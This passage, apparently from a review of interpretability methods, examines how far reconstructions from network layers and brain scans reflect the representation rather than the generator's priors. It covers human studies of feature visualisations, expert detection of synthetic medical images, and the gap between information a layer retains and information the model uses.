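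Nanda and colleagues conclude that LPIPS ranks networks in the same order as people do. This holds for large differences between networks, but not for all small ones. Among the three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, people scored ResNet50 highest, while LPIPS scored VGG16 highest. LPIPS also gave the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet18 87% on the survey images, although the network scored 63% in the comparison of regularisers. Nobody has shown people the three versions of the same reconstructions, so the regulariser's effect on human judgements is still unmeasured.

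### Realistic pictures of the wrong thing

Generative decoders nearly always produce something recognisable, so their errors are harder to notice than those of a method that produces static when it fails. Researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain activity have studied this problem most closely. They usually use a statistical model to translate a brain scan into the features that an AI model would compute for the picture the person saw, then use a generator to turn those features into an image.

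In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both predict CLIP features, including those of a written description of the picture, and pass them to a diffusion model. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which the methods were built for, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the pictures' layout and meaning. StableDiffusionReconstruction also captured their meaning, though its images were slightly worse than those its developers had published.

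Shirakawa and colleagues then tested the methods on Deeprecon, another collection of brain scans, whose test pictures come from different categories than its training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were often wrong. When the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced realistic images that looked little like it. An older method called iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match those predicted from the scan, gave less polished but more faithful results on both collections.

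The original collection had made the task much easier than it seemed. Its pictures fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and most of these groups appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers removed one group from training and tested on it, the predicted features often failed to point to the right group. When they compared each prediction with the true features of the test picture and 8,859 training pictures, the predicted CLIP features used by Brain-Diffuser almost never identified the right picture. The method had mostly recognised a familiar category and generated a plausible example of it.

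The statistical model that translates the scans helps to explain this. With ridge regression, a common choice, the predicted features are always a weighted sum of the features in the training set:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ are the features of the $i$-th training picture, and the scan affects only the weights $m_i$. Suppose the features are three numbers, and the training set contains only (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Every prediction will then have 0 in third place, even if the person sees a picture with features (2, 2, 5). Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse* and think it may be even worse in more flexible models. A decoder for a neural network could have a similar problem if, for example, its training set contained only healthy X-rays and an inspector used it to look for tumours.

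### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Each image shown for StableDiffusionReconstruction was the one that best resembled the test picture out of five generated. To test the effect of this selection alone, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in the scan, among the test pictures. They shuffled every voxel separately, so the scans should no longer have contained any information about which picture the person had seen. They then ran the method five times on each shuffled scan and kept the best image. Some of the results still looked convincingly like the pictures.

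This experiment shows that a generator and a selection rule can produce a good match without any relevant information. The researchers present examples but do not count how often the images convinced anyone, so the experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate. Anywhere from a few to most of the pictures might have passed a blind test.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, compiles results from a fairer comparison. About 500 raters had to tell the reconstruction of a picture from one that the same method had made from a different brain pattern, so both images benefited from the same generator. For pictures that people had seen, StableDiffusionReconstruction scored 49.6%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Five other methods, including Brain-Diffuser and iCNN, scored between 75% and 84%. Those methods had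 recovered something from the scans, though the test doesn't show whether it was more than the picture's category.

A test of this kind can be surprisingly easy to pass. Suppose the test pictures fall equally into $k$ categories and a method recovers the category but nothing else. When the wrong picture comes from another category, the method identifies the right one with probability $q$. Otherwise it can only guess. Shirakawa and colleagues give its accuracy as

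$$\frac{1}{k} \times 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With ten categories and perfect recognition of the category, this is 95%, even though the reconstruction contains nothing specific to the picture.

The choice of measure can also inflate the score. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis by their own group in which images made only from predicted CLIP features differed substantially from the originals. Comparing CLIP features still picked the correct original from two candidates about 75% of the time, because the method had made the images to match those features. Comparing pixels gave a result close to chance. These results were measured, whereas Kamitani and Shirakawa's likelihood ratios for realism and for picking out the original rest on assumed rates.

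### How much of the scan a reconstruction needs

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a good reconstruction comes from the brain by restricting how much of the scan could reach the generator. They trained a model to compress the roughly 14,000 voxels from the visual areas into a short list of numbers, and the rest of the method had to work from that list. With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% to 100% of its original score, depending on which of four measures they used. The 50 numbers overlapped in content, so about 16 independent ones would have captured nearly all their variation.

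Mayo and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent success comes from the generator. Their other comparisons support this, since the same methods already scored high when trained on random numbers instead of scans, and the generators still scored fairly low when given perfect features. The information in a scan could therefore change the score only within a limited range, which made a good score weaker evidence about the scan than it seemed.

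The percentages need careful reading because the original score includes what the generator achieves without a scan. Suppose, for illustration, that the method scores 0.40 with random input, 0.60 with the full scan and 0.57 with the compressed one. The compressed scan then keeps 95% of the score but only 85% of the improvement over random input. Fifty numbers can also hold enough information to identify a single picture. They take up 1,600 bits at ordinary computer precision, and singling out one picture from 8,860 takes only about 13. Noise greatly reduces the information in the scans, but the result still doesn't prove that the method used only a rough category.

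Zhang and colleagues propose a way to separate the category from the individual picture. They run the whole method on a scan from another trial and record how much its score falls. As a share of the score above chance, the dependence on the scan is

$$D = \frac{S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{mismatched}}}{S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a method scores 80% with the right scan and guessing would give 50%. If a scan from another category also gives 50%, $D$ is 1, and all of the improvement over guessing depends on the scan. If a scan for a different picture in the same category gives 75%, $D$ is 5/30, or about 0.17, so most of the improvement comes from knowing the category.

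Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as a proposal that still needs validation. They also checked ten published studies of imagined pictures for controls of this kind, including simpler tests against chance. One study reported such a control in a form readers could fully check, and five did so partially.

### Where networks differ from brains

These results do not carry over directly to artificial networks. Brain scans are noisy and incomplete, and researchers can collect only a limited number from each person. With an artificial network, they can record the activations exactly and in full, for as many inputs as they like. They also don't need a statistical model to guess the features, as they do with a scan. They can therefore recover more of the original input, so a faithful reconstruction is less surprising.

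Shirakawa and colleagues showed this with VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier. They computed its exact activations for several pictures and tried to recover the pictures from them in three ways. Adjusting the pixels directly worked reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. A weak prior, which favours the general structure of images but hasn't learned from photographs, extended this to the 13th layer. A generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th.

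The network was the same each time, so anyone who relied on the pixel search alone would have concluded that the picture disappeared several layers earlier than it did. Priors can add false detail, but they can also help recover information that a simpler method misses. But Shirakawa and colleagues judged these recoveries by eye and did not run the generator on mismatched activations, so some of the detail at the deepest layers may have come from the generator.

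Exact activations do not guarantee a faithful reconstruction either. When researchers gave StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser the exact features of a picture instead of features predicted from a brain scan, the methods returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance. A photograph of a dog on a beach might come back as a different dog on a different beach. Brain-Diffuser also uses features from an autoencoder, and these alone produced images close to the originals, while the CLIP features did not.

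### How good reconstructions from networks now look

A method Perera and colleagues published in November 2026 shows what is now possible with exact activations. It uses *flow matching*, in which a network learns to move a random starting point, step by step, to a realistic image. Many earlier methods start from pure noise, but this one uses the representation to predict the average of the possible images and how they vary around it. It then picks a random starting point from that range, and the representation also guides each step towards the final image.

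They trained the method on 68,410 photographs and tested it on another 4,474, using representations from five recent image networks. They also retrained several competing methods under the same conditions. The table compares three of the methods on ConvNeXt. DO is a simple one-step method, and FeatInv is the diffusion method of Neukirch and colleagues.

| Measure | DO | FeatInv | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
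| Pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 20.85 | 15.17 | 20.78 |
| Visible difference from the original, by LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.648 | 0.346 | 0.171 |
| Image quality judged without the original (higher is better) | 20.75 | 71.94 | 68.27 |
| Distance from the original's representation (lower is better) | 0.208 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| CLIP gives the image and the original the same label | 24.1% | 72.4% | 80.6% |

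DO is slightly ahead on pixel accuracy, though CLIP rarely labels its images correctly. FeatInv's images score best on a measure of image quality that doesn't use the originals, but their visible difference from the originals is about twice that of flow matching. An inspector who sees only the reconstructions can't compare them with the originals either, so choosing the method with the best-looking images would mean choosing FeatInv over the more faithful flow matching.

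All of these scores come from software, as Perera and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images. Automated scores can differ from human ones. In the results that Zhang and colleagues compiled, people identified the right reconstruction from iCNN's images of imagined pictures 66% of the time, while a comparison using CLIP did so 42% of the time for the same images. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

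Perera and colleagues also tested what happens when a representation loses information. They compressed ConvNeXt's activations enough to lower its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, then retrained every method on the compressed activations. For flow matching, the visible difference from the originals doubled, from 0.171 to 0.353, but the images as a group were still far more realistic than DO's. Their FID, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real photographs, worsened from 4.2 to 10.3, while DO's was 106 even with intact activations. Perera and colleagues explain that when the features carry less information, the method has to generate more of the image. An inspector would therefore see little sign in the pictures that much more of their content is now invented.

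To choose the generator's starting points, Perera and colleagues estimate how uncertain each part of the image is, given the representation. An inspector could look at the resulting map beside the reconstruction and discount details in the most uncertain areas. The map is an imperfect guide, because it also includes the error of the network that predicts the average image, and it reflects the photographs in the training set. It could show low uncertainty about the colour of the sky only because nearly every sky in training was blue.

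### An experiment that would settle it for one model

The most direct test is to change what the decoder expects while leaving the network unchanged. For example, when Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed a blue bus from the object detector DETR, it came out red, and the decoder may have supplied the colour. To test this, researchers could digitally recolour the buses in the training photographs and train two generative decoders on DETR's representations, one with 90% red buses and 10% blue, and the other with the proportions reversed. They would then run both decoders many times on the representation of the same blue bus.

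For a decoder that has learned its training data well, Bayes's theorem gives the odds that the bus comes out blue, where $\phi$ is the representation:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{blue} \mid \phi)}{\Pr(\text{red} \mid \phi)} = \frac{p(\phi \mid \text{blue})}{p(\phi \mid \text{red})} \times \frac{\text{share of blue buses in training}}{\text{share of red buses in training}}$$

The first fraction on the right depends on the network and the second on the decoder's training data. Comparing the two decoders separates them:

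| What the representation contributes | Blue results: decoder trained on 10% blue buses | Blue results: decoder trained on 90% blue buses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about colour (a ratio of 1) | 10% | 90% |
| Some evidence for blue (a ratio of 9) | 50% | 99% |
| Conclusive evidence for blue | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The decoder biased toward blue buses returns a blue bus at least 90% of the time in every case, so it is almost useless by itself. The decoder biased toward red buses gives a clear answer, because if it keeps returning blue ones, the colour must have come from DETR.

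If both decoders mostly return the colour they were trained on, DETR may have lost the photograph's original colour, or the decoders may have failed to extract it. Researchers can check by running red and blue versions of the same photograph through DETR. If the two representations are identical, no decoder could recover the difference. Usually the representations will differ at least slightly, and then a stronger decoder is worth trying before concluding that the colour is gone.

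An expert could judge every run blind, with reconstructions from the representations of other buses mixed in as negative controls. The computation required is modest by current standards. Training the flow-matching method for ConvNeXt took 56 hours on one A100, a common data-centre processor, so training two such decoders would take about 112 hours.

The experiment works best for properties that software can change without changing anything else, such as the colour of a bus or the pitch of a birdsong. For a feature like the irregular pigment network of a mole, researchers would have to assemble the two training sets from real photographs, and any other difference between the patients could affect the result.

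## How accurately people read reconstructions, and whether expertise helps

A reconstruction that faithfully shows what a layer retains is useful only if people read it correctly. Since 2012, researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with everyday photographs and online volunteers. Only the surveys on metamers and the oldest of these studies used reconstructions of particular inputs. The rest used feature visualisations, and most of them asked people to predict how part of a network would respond to new images.

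### Naming objects in inverted features

In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) studied HOG, the summary of edge directions that object detectors of the time relied on and that Dosovitskiy and Brox later inverted. They used four methods to reconstruct 2,000 photograph patches, each containing an object, from their HOG numbers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had passed a training course and a test, chose which of 20 categories each reconstruction showed. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

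The method that worked best, called a paired dictionary, learns matching sets of image fragments and HOG fragments from a large collection of photographs. It describes the HOG numbers as a mixture of HOG fragments, then mixes the matching image fragments in the same proportions. For comparison, some workers saw the glyph, a display that uses short strokes to show the edge directions in each part of the patch.

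| What people saw | Pixel similarity to the original (1 is perfect) | Right category |
|---|---|---|
| Average of similar patches from a database | 0.67 | 28% |
| Statistically most likely image | 0.66 | 26% |
| Image found by a direct search | 0.62 | 36% |
| Paired dictionary | 0.64 | 38% |
| Glyph | not applicable | 19% |

The two methods that came closest to the original pixels were the hardest of the four for people to read. Both average over many possible images, so their results are blurred. Choosing a decoder by pixel accuracy could therefore give inspectors images that are harder to read.

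Accuracy with the paired dictionary ranged from 9% for potted plants to 68% for television screens and people. The categories that viewers found difficult were mostly difficult for a leading HOG-based detector too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vondrick and colleagues conclude that people can predict a detector's performance by looking at the reconstructions. The correlation suggests that the same loss of information limits both viewers and the detector. However, a television screen has a distinctive outline and might be easy to recognise in any degraded picture. A comparison with blurred photographs would have shown how much of the correlation is specific to HOG.

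*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), an expanded version of the work, compared people with the detector. For each of several categories, 25 people judged whether each of about 5,000 reconstructed patches contained the object, and about a fifth of the patches did. Their combined judgements were as accurate as the detector's for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. Vondrick and colleagues suspect that people did worse in that last category because humans are good at "fabricating people in abstract drawings". If so, viewers were adding what they expected to see, much as a generative prior does. When workers saw the original photographs of chairs instead, their accuracy was nearly perfect, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

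The reconstructions also helped explain some of the detector's mistakes. It had confidently reported a car in a patch of sea water, and the reconstruction of that patch did look like a car. Reconstructions of several other confident false detections were similarly convincing. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG itself caused these mistakes, so a better learning algorithm or more training data probably wouldn't remove them. Because an audit examines the representation, an inspector who saw a car in that reconstruction would be reading it correctly, even though the photograph showed water.

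### Predicting which image activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured what people learn from synthesised images. They tested units from many layers of Inception-V1, where each unit was a whole channel, meaning one filter's responses across the image. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. People who saw no reference images were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

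In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with real photographs that strongly activated the unit. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident when they were right. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the figures were 72% and 91%. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, they scored about 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph.

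Researchers often publish visualisations of hand-picked units, which might make the method look better than it is. Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked units with randomly chosen ones and found only a small, statistically non-significant difference.

People had to choose between photographs with some of the highest and lowest activations in a large collection, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task closer to what an auditor needs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a plain square. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows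 that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should be able to do this.

The study involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. The workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% without references. Simple rules that ignore the unit did about as well. For example, always choosing the version that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time. Workers could therefore have achieved much of their score by assuming that a unit responds to whatever is prominent in the picture.

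The tasks have different chance levels, so their raw scores are hard to compare. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share of answers they know is

$$k = \frac{c - g}{1 - g}$$

where $c$ is the proportion of right answers and $g$ is the proportion that guessing would get right.

| Task | What people saw | Right by guessing | Right answers | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
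| Name the object (Vondrick and colleagues) | Glyph | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| | Paired dictionary | 5% | 38% | 35% |
| Choose the more activating photograph (Borowski and colleagues) | One synthetic image | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| | One photograph | 50% | 73% | 46% |
| | 18 synthetic images, first experiment | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| | 18 photographs, first experiment | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Choose the more activating covered photograph (Zimmermann and colleagues) | No references | 50% | 60% | 20% |
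| | Synthetic images | 50% | 67% | 34% |

In the row without references, participants had learned nothing about the unit, yet this correction makes it seem that they knew the answer a fifth of the time. A fairer baseline is the score people get when the references contain no useful information, which is a kind of negative control.

### A control for the prediction task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran this control on Borowski and colleagues' task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the weakly activating ones. If the task required knowing what activates the unit, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

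Colin and colleagues explain that people can reject the wrong photograph by noticing what the unit does not respond to. If the weakly activating references all show corn, for example, a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer. This isn't purely an artefact, because what fails to activate a unit is real information about it. But a high score doesn't prove that someone understands what activates the unit.

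The control also affects comparisons between networks. Earlier work had given ResNet-50 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method of correction, because ResNet-50's higher baseline also left it less room to improve. If each network's baseline replaces $g$ in the formula above, both networks score about 57%. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference meant little.

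### Newer networks and harder questions

The most extensive of these studies is Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). It applied Borowski and colleagues' task to 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

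People scored about 80% on every network when the references were photographs, and lower when they were synthetic images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer seemed somewhat harder. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's synthetic images more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. People had originally compared the photographs that activated a unit most and least. In the harder versions, they compared photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Few inputs push a unit to the top of its range, so an auditor mostly needs to predict less extreme responses. According to Geirhos and colleagues'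 theorem, a viewer cannot reliably infer these responses from the extremes.

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2023) used a matching task with five sets of natural images to estimate the most that people could learn from visualisations. They concluded that it was not enough to explain the hidden units.

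Better pictures may help. In a study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people predicted which of two images would activate an output unit more. They did better with pictures from a newer method, MACO, than with those from the method Borowski and colleagues had tested. But output units are a favourable case, because each stands for a category that people can name.

Görgün and colleagues compared their method with MACO and others in a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well each picture matched a given word or a set of reference photographs, and described other pictures in their own words. Their method did best on all three tasks. These tasks measure whether people recognise the intended subject, but not whether they can predict what the network will do.

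### Confidence and agreement

An inspector's confidence would be a useful guide if it rose and fell with accuracy. With photographs, Borowski and colleagues' participants were more accurate and also more confident in their correct answers. Colin and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in the main part of their 2026 study, which tested six vision transformers with 377 people. They broke each network's activity into thousands of more specific features and showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps for each feature. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

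People were most confident about features from DINOv2, a widely used network trained on unlabelled images, with an average rating of 3.68. But DINOv2 had the lowest median score on the clicking task, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer of similar size trained on labelled images scored 86, with a slightly lower average confidence of 3.61. Different people's descriptions also agreed least for DINOv2's features. Six networks are too few to establish how confidence relates to accuracy in general, but the DINOv2 result shows that people can be confident in poor descriptions.

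Agreement between inspectors was also limited. In the 2021 study with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement. Average kappa between workers was at most 0.40, and it was relatively low among workers who had seen synthetic images. The researchers suggest that people interpret real photographs more consistently because real photographs are more familiar.

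### Two kinds of expertise

Several of these studies compared lay people with experts in neural networks or computer vision. Vondrick and colleagues gave the glyphs to PhD students in computer vision, who named 23% of the objects correctly, compared with 19% for online workers. The students never saw the reconstructions, so nobody knows whether their training would have helped with those. Online workers did better with any of the four kinds of reconstruction than the students did with the glyphs, so a more readable picture helped more than technical knowledge.

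Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and participants familiar with image networks or visualisation methods, but their study could easily have missed a small one. Individual scores varied by about ten percentage points, so with 23 people in two groups, the study had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 11 points or more. In the task with covered photographs, the two researchers who designed the experiment scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

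These results support part of Nussbaum's case for inspection, namely that an ornithologist shouldn't need to know what a network layer is. They don't show whether knowing the subject helps, because nearly everyone can recognise a dog or a chair, so the researchers could not compare people with and without relevant knowledge of the data. Reading an EEG or a chest X-ray, by contrast, takes years of training, which an audit by domain experts depends on.

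Expertise could make readings more or less accurate. An expert may notice a faint detail that a lay person would miss, but may also unconsciously complete a vague shape into a familiar lesion because they know what ought to be there. Vondrick and colleagues' workers may have completed vague shapes into people in the same way.

### Experts and generated signals

The closest evidence on people with expertise in the data comes from a different task, telling generated signals from real ones. Experts who could tell that a trace or scan was artificial might also be able to tell which parts of a reconstruction the decoder had made up.

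Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2023), in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models*, trained a diffusion model to generate ten-second heart traces from a list of diagnostic labels. They showed a cardiologist 22 pairs of traces, each with one real and one generated, and asked whether either looked synthetic. The cardiologist called 5 of the 22 generated traces synthetic, and also 5 of the 22 real ones. The hit rate and false alarm rate were both 23%, a likelihood ratio of 1, so in this test the cardiologist's suspicion of a trace was no evidence that it was synthetic. With so few traces, though, each true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%, and other cardiologists might do better.

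The cardiologist also judged whether each trace fitted its diagnostic labels, and accepted 15 of the generated traces but 10 of the real ones. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff take this as a sign that the generated traces are accurate. The difference could be due to chance, but generators may tend to produce textbook examples, which are more clear-cut than traces from real patients. If so, an expert could find a reconstruction more convincing than the recording it came from.

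In a smaller test with four normal traces, the cardiologist rejected the real one, citing voltage changes in some leads and a main spike that grew too slowly across the chest electrodes. The cardiologist accepted the diffusion model's trace because of its well-defined waves and regular intervals. Both verdicts were wrong, but the explanations were specific and medically sensible, so an auditor who read only those would have had no reason to doubt the verdicts.

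*Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) describes a larger test of this kind, in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT or a specialised model called RoentGen. Only 41% of the radiologists suspected that any images were synthetic before the researchers told them, according to Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Once they knew, their average accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On RoentGen's chest X-rays, individual scores ranged from 62% to 78%, as RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* reports.

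JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI improved detection in the study. But radiologists who specialize in bones and joints did significantly better than others, according to RSNA, so knowledge of the specific kind of data may help more than seniority.

Studies of other medical images have found much the same. In *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network*, 40 readers judged retina images correctly 54% of the time. Experience made no overall difference, though one comparison, between residents and the most experienced readers, was statistically significant. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers judged body CT scans correctly 59% of the time, with no significant difference between experience groups. For stomach images,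 *An Image Turing Test on Realistic Gastroscopy Images* reports 63% accuracy for endoscopists with less than five years' experience, and 60% and 59% for the two more experienced groups.

Experts' accuracy varies widely around the average. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, six radiologists averaged 67% in one test and 70% in another with a different generator, but individual scores in the first test ranged from 46% to 91%. The radiologists barely agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.10 and 0.14. One scored 48% in the first test and 91% in the second, so an expert's error rate with one generator may be a poor guide to their error rate with another.

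### Reading the content and knowing its source

Experts do much better when they only have to say what a generated image shows. In the study of 17 radiologists, about 92% of diagnoses were correct for both real and generated X-rays. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, three radiologists looked for a type of leg fracture in real and generated X-rays of infants. They read 94% of the generated images and 90% of the real ones correctly, and they agreed with one another more on the generated images (kappa of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the real ones).

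This suggests that experts in an audit could agree about a reconstruction and still be wrong about what the layer kept. Suppose a layer discards the information about a fracture and the decoder draws a clear, typical one in its place. Three radiologists could independently describe the fracture correctly and agree almost perfectly, but they would be wrong to conclude that the layer had kept it, because their agreement is evidence only of what the picture contains.

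These detection tests are an imperfect substitute for a test of reconstructions. Participants looked for any sign that an image was artificial, whereas an auditor already knows that the whole reconstruction is artificial and wants to know which details depend on the representation. An auditor may also have the original for comparison, which makes the task easier. Generators made for realism may also produce fewer visible faults than a decoder that has to match a network's activity as well.

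None of these studies asked domain experts to read reconstructions from a network's layers and checked their answers against what the layers had retained. The physicians' audits of classifiers, Nussbaum's work on birdsong, and Schirrmeister and Ball's work on EEG didn't do this either.

### A trial with domain experts

Such a trial could use a bird classifier and four groups of 16 people: birdsong experts who understand neural networks, birdsong experts who don't, network researchers who know little about birds, and people who know little about either. This would separate the effects of the two kinds of expertise. If individual scores vary by ten percentage points, as they did in Borowski and colleagues' study, comparing the 32 birdsong experts with the other 32 participants would probably detect a difference of about seven points.

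The researchers would choose one layer and one decoder in advance, then find a detail that the layer certainly retains. They could take recordings of a species whose song has a four-note phrase, digitally remove one note from the phrase in half of the recordings, and run them all through the network. If software that counts notes finds the right number in nearly every reconstruction, the layer retains the number of notes.

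Each participant would hear 60 recordings, each paired with a reconstruction, and say whether the network had kept the phrase in that recording. In half of the pairs, as a negative control, the reconstruction would come from another bird of the same species. Participants should not know how many pairs are mismatched. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* describes a similar precaution, in which four radiologists did not know what proportion of the images was synthetic. Participants would also rate their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could check whether confident answers were more often right.

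The trial needs to measure hits and false alarms separately, because expertise could increase both. Suppose lay people say that the network kept the phrase in 60% of the genuine pairs and 30% of the mismatched ones, while birdsong experts say so in 90% and 45%. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 2 in both groups, so an expert's "yes" is no stronger evidence than a lay person's, but an expert's "no" is much stronger evidence. If there was initially a 50% chance that the layer kept the phrase, a lay person's "no" lowers it to 36%, and an expert's lowers it to 15%. In that case, experts would be more useful for finding what a network has lost than for confirming what it has kept.

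## Recoverable information and used information: comparison with probing

Even if birdsong experts could tell from a reconstruction exactly which details a layer keeps, they would not know which of those details affect the network's answer, because the later layers can leave many of them unused.

### A layer that keeps more than the model uses

Suppose a layer takes in two samples of a recording and outputs their sum and their difference (the first minus the second). For (3, 1), it outputs 4 and 2. The rest of the network classifies a recording as loud if the sum is over 5, and the difference has no effect.

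The original is easy to reconstruct, since half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1. An expert who listens to the reconstruction will hear a falling sound and correctly report that the layer kept the fall. A probe trained to tell rising recordings from falling ones will always be right, because it only has to check the sign of the difference. Since the expert and the probe agree, an auditor could easily conclude that the model classifies recordings by whether they rise or fall.

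Erasing the difference shows that the network doesn't use it. If we replace every difference with the same number, such as 0, and run the rest of the network, no answer changes. If we do the same to the sum, the network gives every recording the same answer.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a similar case at the final step of a model, where the model picks the answer with the highest score. One of the scores determines the correct answer exactly, but the model always picks the same option. A probe on the scores would always be right, even when the model was wrong.

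### When everything is recoverable

These examples would matter little if real networks kept only what they needed, but language models keep everything. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the standard kind of language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. If $s$ and $s'$ are different prompts and $\theta_T$ is the model's weights after $T$ steps of training, then

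$$\Pr\left[\, r(s;\theta_T) = r(s';\theta_T) \,\right] = 0$$

where $r$ is the state at the last position and the probability is over the random weights from which training starts.

The layer that only adds two samples shows why exceptions are so rare. It gives (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same output because its two weights are exactly equal, which two weights drawn at random would never be. Nikolaou and colleagues extend this idea to a whole network. They show that the distance between two prompts' states depends so smoothly on the weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have no chance of falling in it. They rule out the first case by finding weights that give the two prompts different states. Finally, they show that training has no chance of moving randomly chosen weights into that set.

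They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover a prompt from the states at all its positions. It tries words, or parts of words, in the first position until the state matches, then moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. SIPIT needs no regulariser or generative prior, so nothing in the recovered prompt comes from the method.

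The proof holds even for a model with random weights, so perfect recovery of a prompt can't show that the model learned to keep it, let alone that the model relies on any particular part of it. And when a probe or an inversion method fails on such a model, Nikolaou and colleagues write, "it is not because the information is missing".

The difference between two states can also be tiny. If one weight of the adding layer is 1 and the other is 1.001, (3, 1) gives 4.001 and (1, 3) gives 4.003. For small whole numbers, we can read the second sample from the decimals and the sum from the whole-number part, so the whole recording is recoverable. But a later layer that responds to the sum will treat the two recordings almost identically. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart. In several language models, *Transformer Injectivity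 & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no identical states at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but it found a modest number after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave networks for images and music to future work. Image classifiers discard information, but their earlier layers keep a lot of it. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani added random noise to a layer's activations before reconstructing the image. In the lower layers of the classifier VGG19, the reconstructed images had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the original images even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original activations. Recovery from higher layers tolerated less noise. They also recovered text almost perfectly from very noisy lower layers of two language models, but not from those of GPT-2, even though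 SIPIT can recover GPT-2's prompts exactly from clean states.

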